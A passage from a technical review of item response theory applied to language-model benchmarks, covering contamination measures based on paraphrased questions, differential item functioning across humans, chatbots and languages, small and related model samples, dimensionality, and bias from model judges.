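(accuracy on originals − accuracy on paraphrases) − the same difference for a clean model

Subtracting the clean model's difference removes any change in difficulty caused by the paraphrasing. This matters on HellaSwag, where even clean models did about 21 percentage points worse on the paraphrases.

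Xiao and Cheng checked the measure on 74 Llama 2 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. The measure averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on legitimate material. Predictably, it did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

Among 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, contamination had to differ between models by about 16 points to noticeably change the ranking. Measured contamination was at most 3.5 points in 95% of real cases, with one outlier, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16.4.

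The conclusion applies best to the ranking as a whole. Zheng and Yang's results show that two rankings can agree closely even when many near-tied models switch places. A move of three places can matter at the top of a leaderboard. The public models also date from around 2024.

If every model has memorised the same questions to the same extent, all the scores rise but the order stays the same. A bias that all judges share is more harmful, because an author they all favour moves up the ranking.

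### Humans, chatbots and translations

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) treated students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group to find exam questions that AI makes easy to cheat on. The study used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-question university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times.

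Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the chemistry questions, and logistic regression flagged 10. All 10 appear on both lists, but the lists show them favouring opposite groups. On question 16, for instance, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. The logistic regression list shows this question favouring chatbots, but the Mantel-Haenszel list shows it favouring students. The directions also conflict for all 10 entrance exam questions that both methods flagged, so the Mantel-Haenszel list probably has its signs reversed.

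A more basic problem is that the analysis counts 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 separate students. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for effective votes that Kohli applied to judges gives about 1.2 independent test-takers per chatbot, or roughly seven for all six chatbots together. The p-values would then be much too small. Counting several runs of one judge as several judges would be the same mistake.

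Translating a question can also change its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on mathematics problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. They used Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings, to measure how similar the question rankings were across languages. For the mathematics problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination.

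Dhar and colleagues then tested each translated question for DIF relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF, with the highest rate (69%) for MMLU in Swahili. The average change in difficulty was 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU, both far larger than the ETS threshold for serious DIF. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. Choosing anchors this way, like purification, probably makes the significance levels too optimistic.

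Adding discrimination and guessing parameters to the Rasch model did not help with shortening tests across languages. The researchers chose MMLU questions in one language and ranked new models in another. The short and full tests had a typical correlation of 0.88 under the Rasch model and 0.73 with the added parameters. Choosing questions by their average accuracy, without IRT, gave 0.88, the same as the Rasch model.

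### Too few models

Benchmark studies usually have thousands of questions and perhaps a few dozen models, while exam designers often have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. Model abilities also tend to form clusters instead of a bell curve. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, the distribution of ability had a long tail of weak models.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the estimates. They simulated responses in 18,000 conditions, using three IRT models and question parameters and ability distributions from six real benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference (a faster approximation), and a neural network of the same kind as PSN-IRT. The classical methods could require too much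 computation for large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. PSN-IRT's data have both problems, since they cover only twelve models, eight strong and four weak.

The best estimate of a question's discrimination is infinite when the question perfectly separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose six models with ability 1 all pass a question of difficulty 0, and six with ability −1 all fail it. With a discrimination of 1, each response has a probability of 0.73, so the probability of all 12 is 0.73¹², or about 2%. With a discrimination of 5, it is 92%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the discrimination grows. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes this problem and a similar one with difficulty, which has no finite estimate when every model passes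 or every model fails. Both patterns are common with only a dozen models.

Difficulty estimates can be stable even with a small sample of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that when researchers removed one of 12 models at a time and re-estimated the difficulties, the new estimates had average correlations of at least 0.97 with the originals. This suggests that individual models have little influence on the estimates. But each re-estimate uses 11 of the same 12 models, so the check doesn't show how the estimates would change with a different set of models.

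*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations in which errors in question parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models. Halving the errors takes four times as many models, and the additional models must be independent. Asking one model the same question again reduces random noise but does not substitute for adding models.

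### Related models and related questions

Even a very large sample may contain few independent models. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU results for 6,544 model entries and warn that many were modified versions of the same original models. On one subject, models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch in a plot of estimated ability against average score.

Researchers can reduce this dependence by removing closely related models. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Zheng and Yang ranked only one model per family from each uploader. Neither rule ensures independence, since models from different companies may share much of their training text.

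Questions can be related as well. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get both questions about it wrong, and a set of problems generated from one template may test a single trick many times. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which presents a benchmark of logical proofs, acknowledges that independence between questions is a more doubtful assumption for some AI benchmarks. Treating related questions as independent makes the standard errors of the ability estimates too small.

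### Can one ability rank all models?

In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue that no single ability can rank language models. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to results from 112 language models on ten benchmarks, without requiring discrimination to be positive. Many questions had zero or negative estimated discrimination, which would mean that better language models do no better on them, or do worse. The fitted model also predicted that nearly all the language models would agree on 42.5% of the questions, but they did so on only 2.7%.

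They also found that stronger models often fail questions that weaker ones answer correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because IRT predicts only the probability of a correct answer. Suppose one model passes 70% of a set of equally difficult questions and another passes 60%. If their responses are independent, the stronger model will fail about 30% of the questions that the weaker one passes, even though a single ability describes both perfectly. Wrong answer keys may also cause some of the negative discriminations, and Land and Bikel use negative discrimination to find such keys.

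As an alternative, Yao and colleagues represent each model and each question by an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The direction of a question's arrow represents its subject and the length its difficulty. A model's ability on a question is how far the model's arrow extends in the question's direction, and

logit P(correct) = ability in that direction − difficulty

Suppose one model's ability vector has a value of 3 for mathematics and 0 for history, and another model's has the reverse. On a mathematics question of difficulty 1, the first model has an 88% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 27% chance. On an equally difficult history question, the chances swap. This approach predicted individual responses better than an earlier method of the same type, which was right 74% of the time.

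Zheng and Yang's data provide stronger evidence for several abilities. Zheng and Yang let the number of dimensions range from 1 to 256 and chose the smallest number that predicted unseen responses about as well as the best. This number was 8 for WinoGrande, 16 or 64 for HellaSwag, and 32 to 128 for the other three benchmarks. Some of these dimensions may reflect shared ancestry among the models instead of distinct skills.

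Other researchers reply that one dimension is often good enough. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that this is because all large language models first learn by predicting internet text, and this shared training may matter more than anything that comes later. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that most pretraining benchmarks measure closely aligned abilities. Truong and colleagues also show that questions can correlate positively even when they require several skills, as long as the skills are positively correlated and none of them makes success less likely. Their search for faulty questions therefore only needs the benchmark to be approximately one-dimensional.

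Takayama and Shimizu found that one dimension dominated more clearly in high school psychology than in abstract algebra. *Messier* found a common signal across agent benchmarks but also considerable variation specific to each benchmark. In the safety data, some benchmarks were negatively correlated.

Agreement with human preferences also depends on which models are in the sample. When Zhou and colleagues compared the ranking from all 41,871 questions with human preferences, Kendall's τ was 0.64 with the weak models included and 0.24 without them. A single ability score easily separates a 2-billion-parameter model from a frontier model, but it may rank similar models poorly. One quality score per answer probably has the same limitation. It may distinguish good authors from bad ones well but miss differences between similarly good authors that are as large as the favouritism an analyst wants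 to measure.

### When a judge marks the benchmark

Some benchmarks have no simple answer key and rely on a judge to mark the responses. Chinese SimpleQA, which came out best overall in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 11 benchmarks, is one of them. If the judge favours a model by φ on every question, the chance that it marks a response correct is

logit P(marked correct) = θ − b + φ

The judge's severity is part of the item difficulty b here. The grades determine only the sum θ + φ of a language model's ability θ and the judge's bias φ toward it, so the IRT estimate of ability includes both. If two language models both have ability 1 and the judge favours one of them by 0.5, their estimated abilities are 1.5 and 1.0.

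A DIF test can detect only differences between questions, so it would miss a judge that favours a model equally on all of them. If the judge favours the model by 0.8 on half the questions and by 0.2 on the rest, the ability estimate rises by the average, 0.5, and the test shows DIF of +0.3 on the first half and −0.3 on the second. The second half then appears biased against the model, even though the judge favours it on every question. Zheng and Yang's method would likewise count an advantage that a model family had on every question as higher ability.

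Ability estimates also reflect other features of the test. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models whose MMLU results appeared on two public leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded whether the model's answer was correct, and the other recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The first tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that performance in tests of AI agents depends as much on the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) as on the model.

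Judge panels have a different sample-size problem. When judges are the items and answers are the test-takers, a study may have thousands of test-takers, so it can estimate each judge's severity and discrimination quite precisely, but it has few items. A model that answers 1,000 well-matched questions has an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.06 logits. If eight judges grade an answer pass/fail and each judge's discrimination is 1, the answer's estimate has a standard error of at least 0.71 logits.

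Averaging over many answers makes an author's estimated quality much more precise but does not increase the number of judges. Benchmark researchers can enlarge a sample by testing older and weaker models, which help show which questions are easy. Weak judges, however, are less useful and can distort the results, as two did in the story-selection study.
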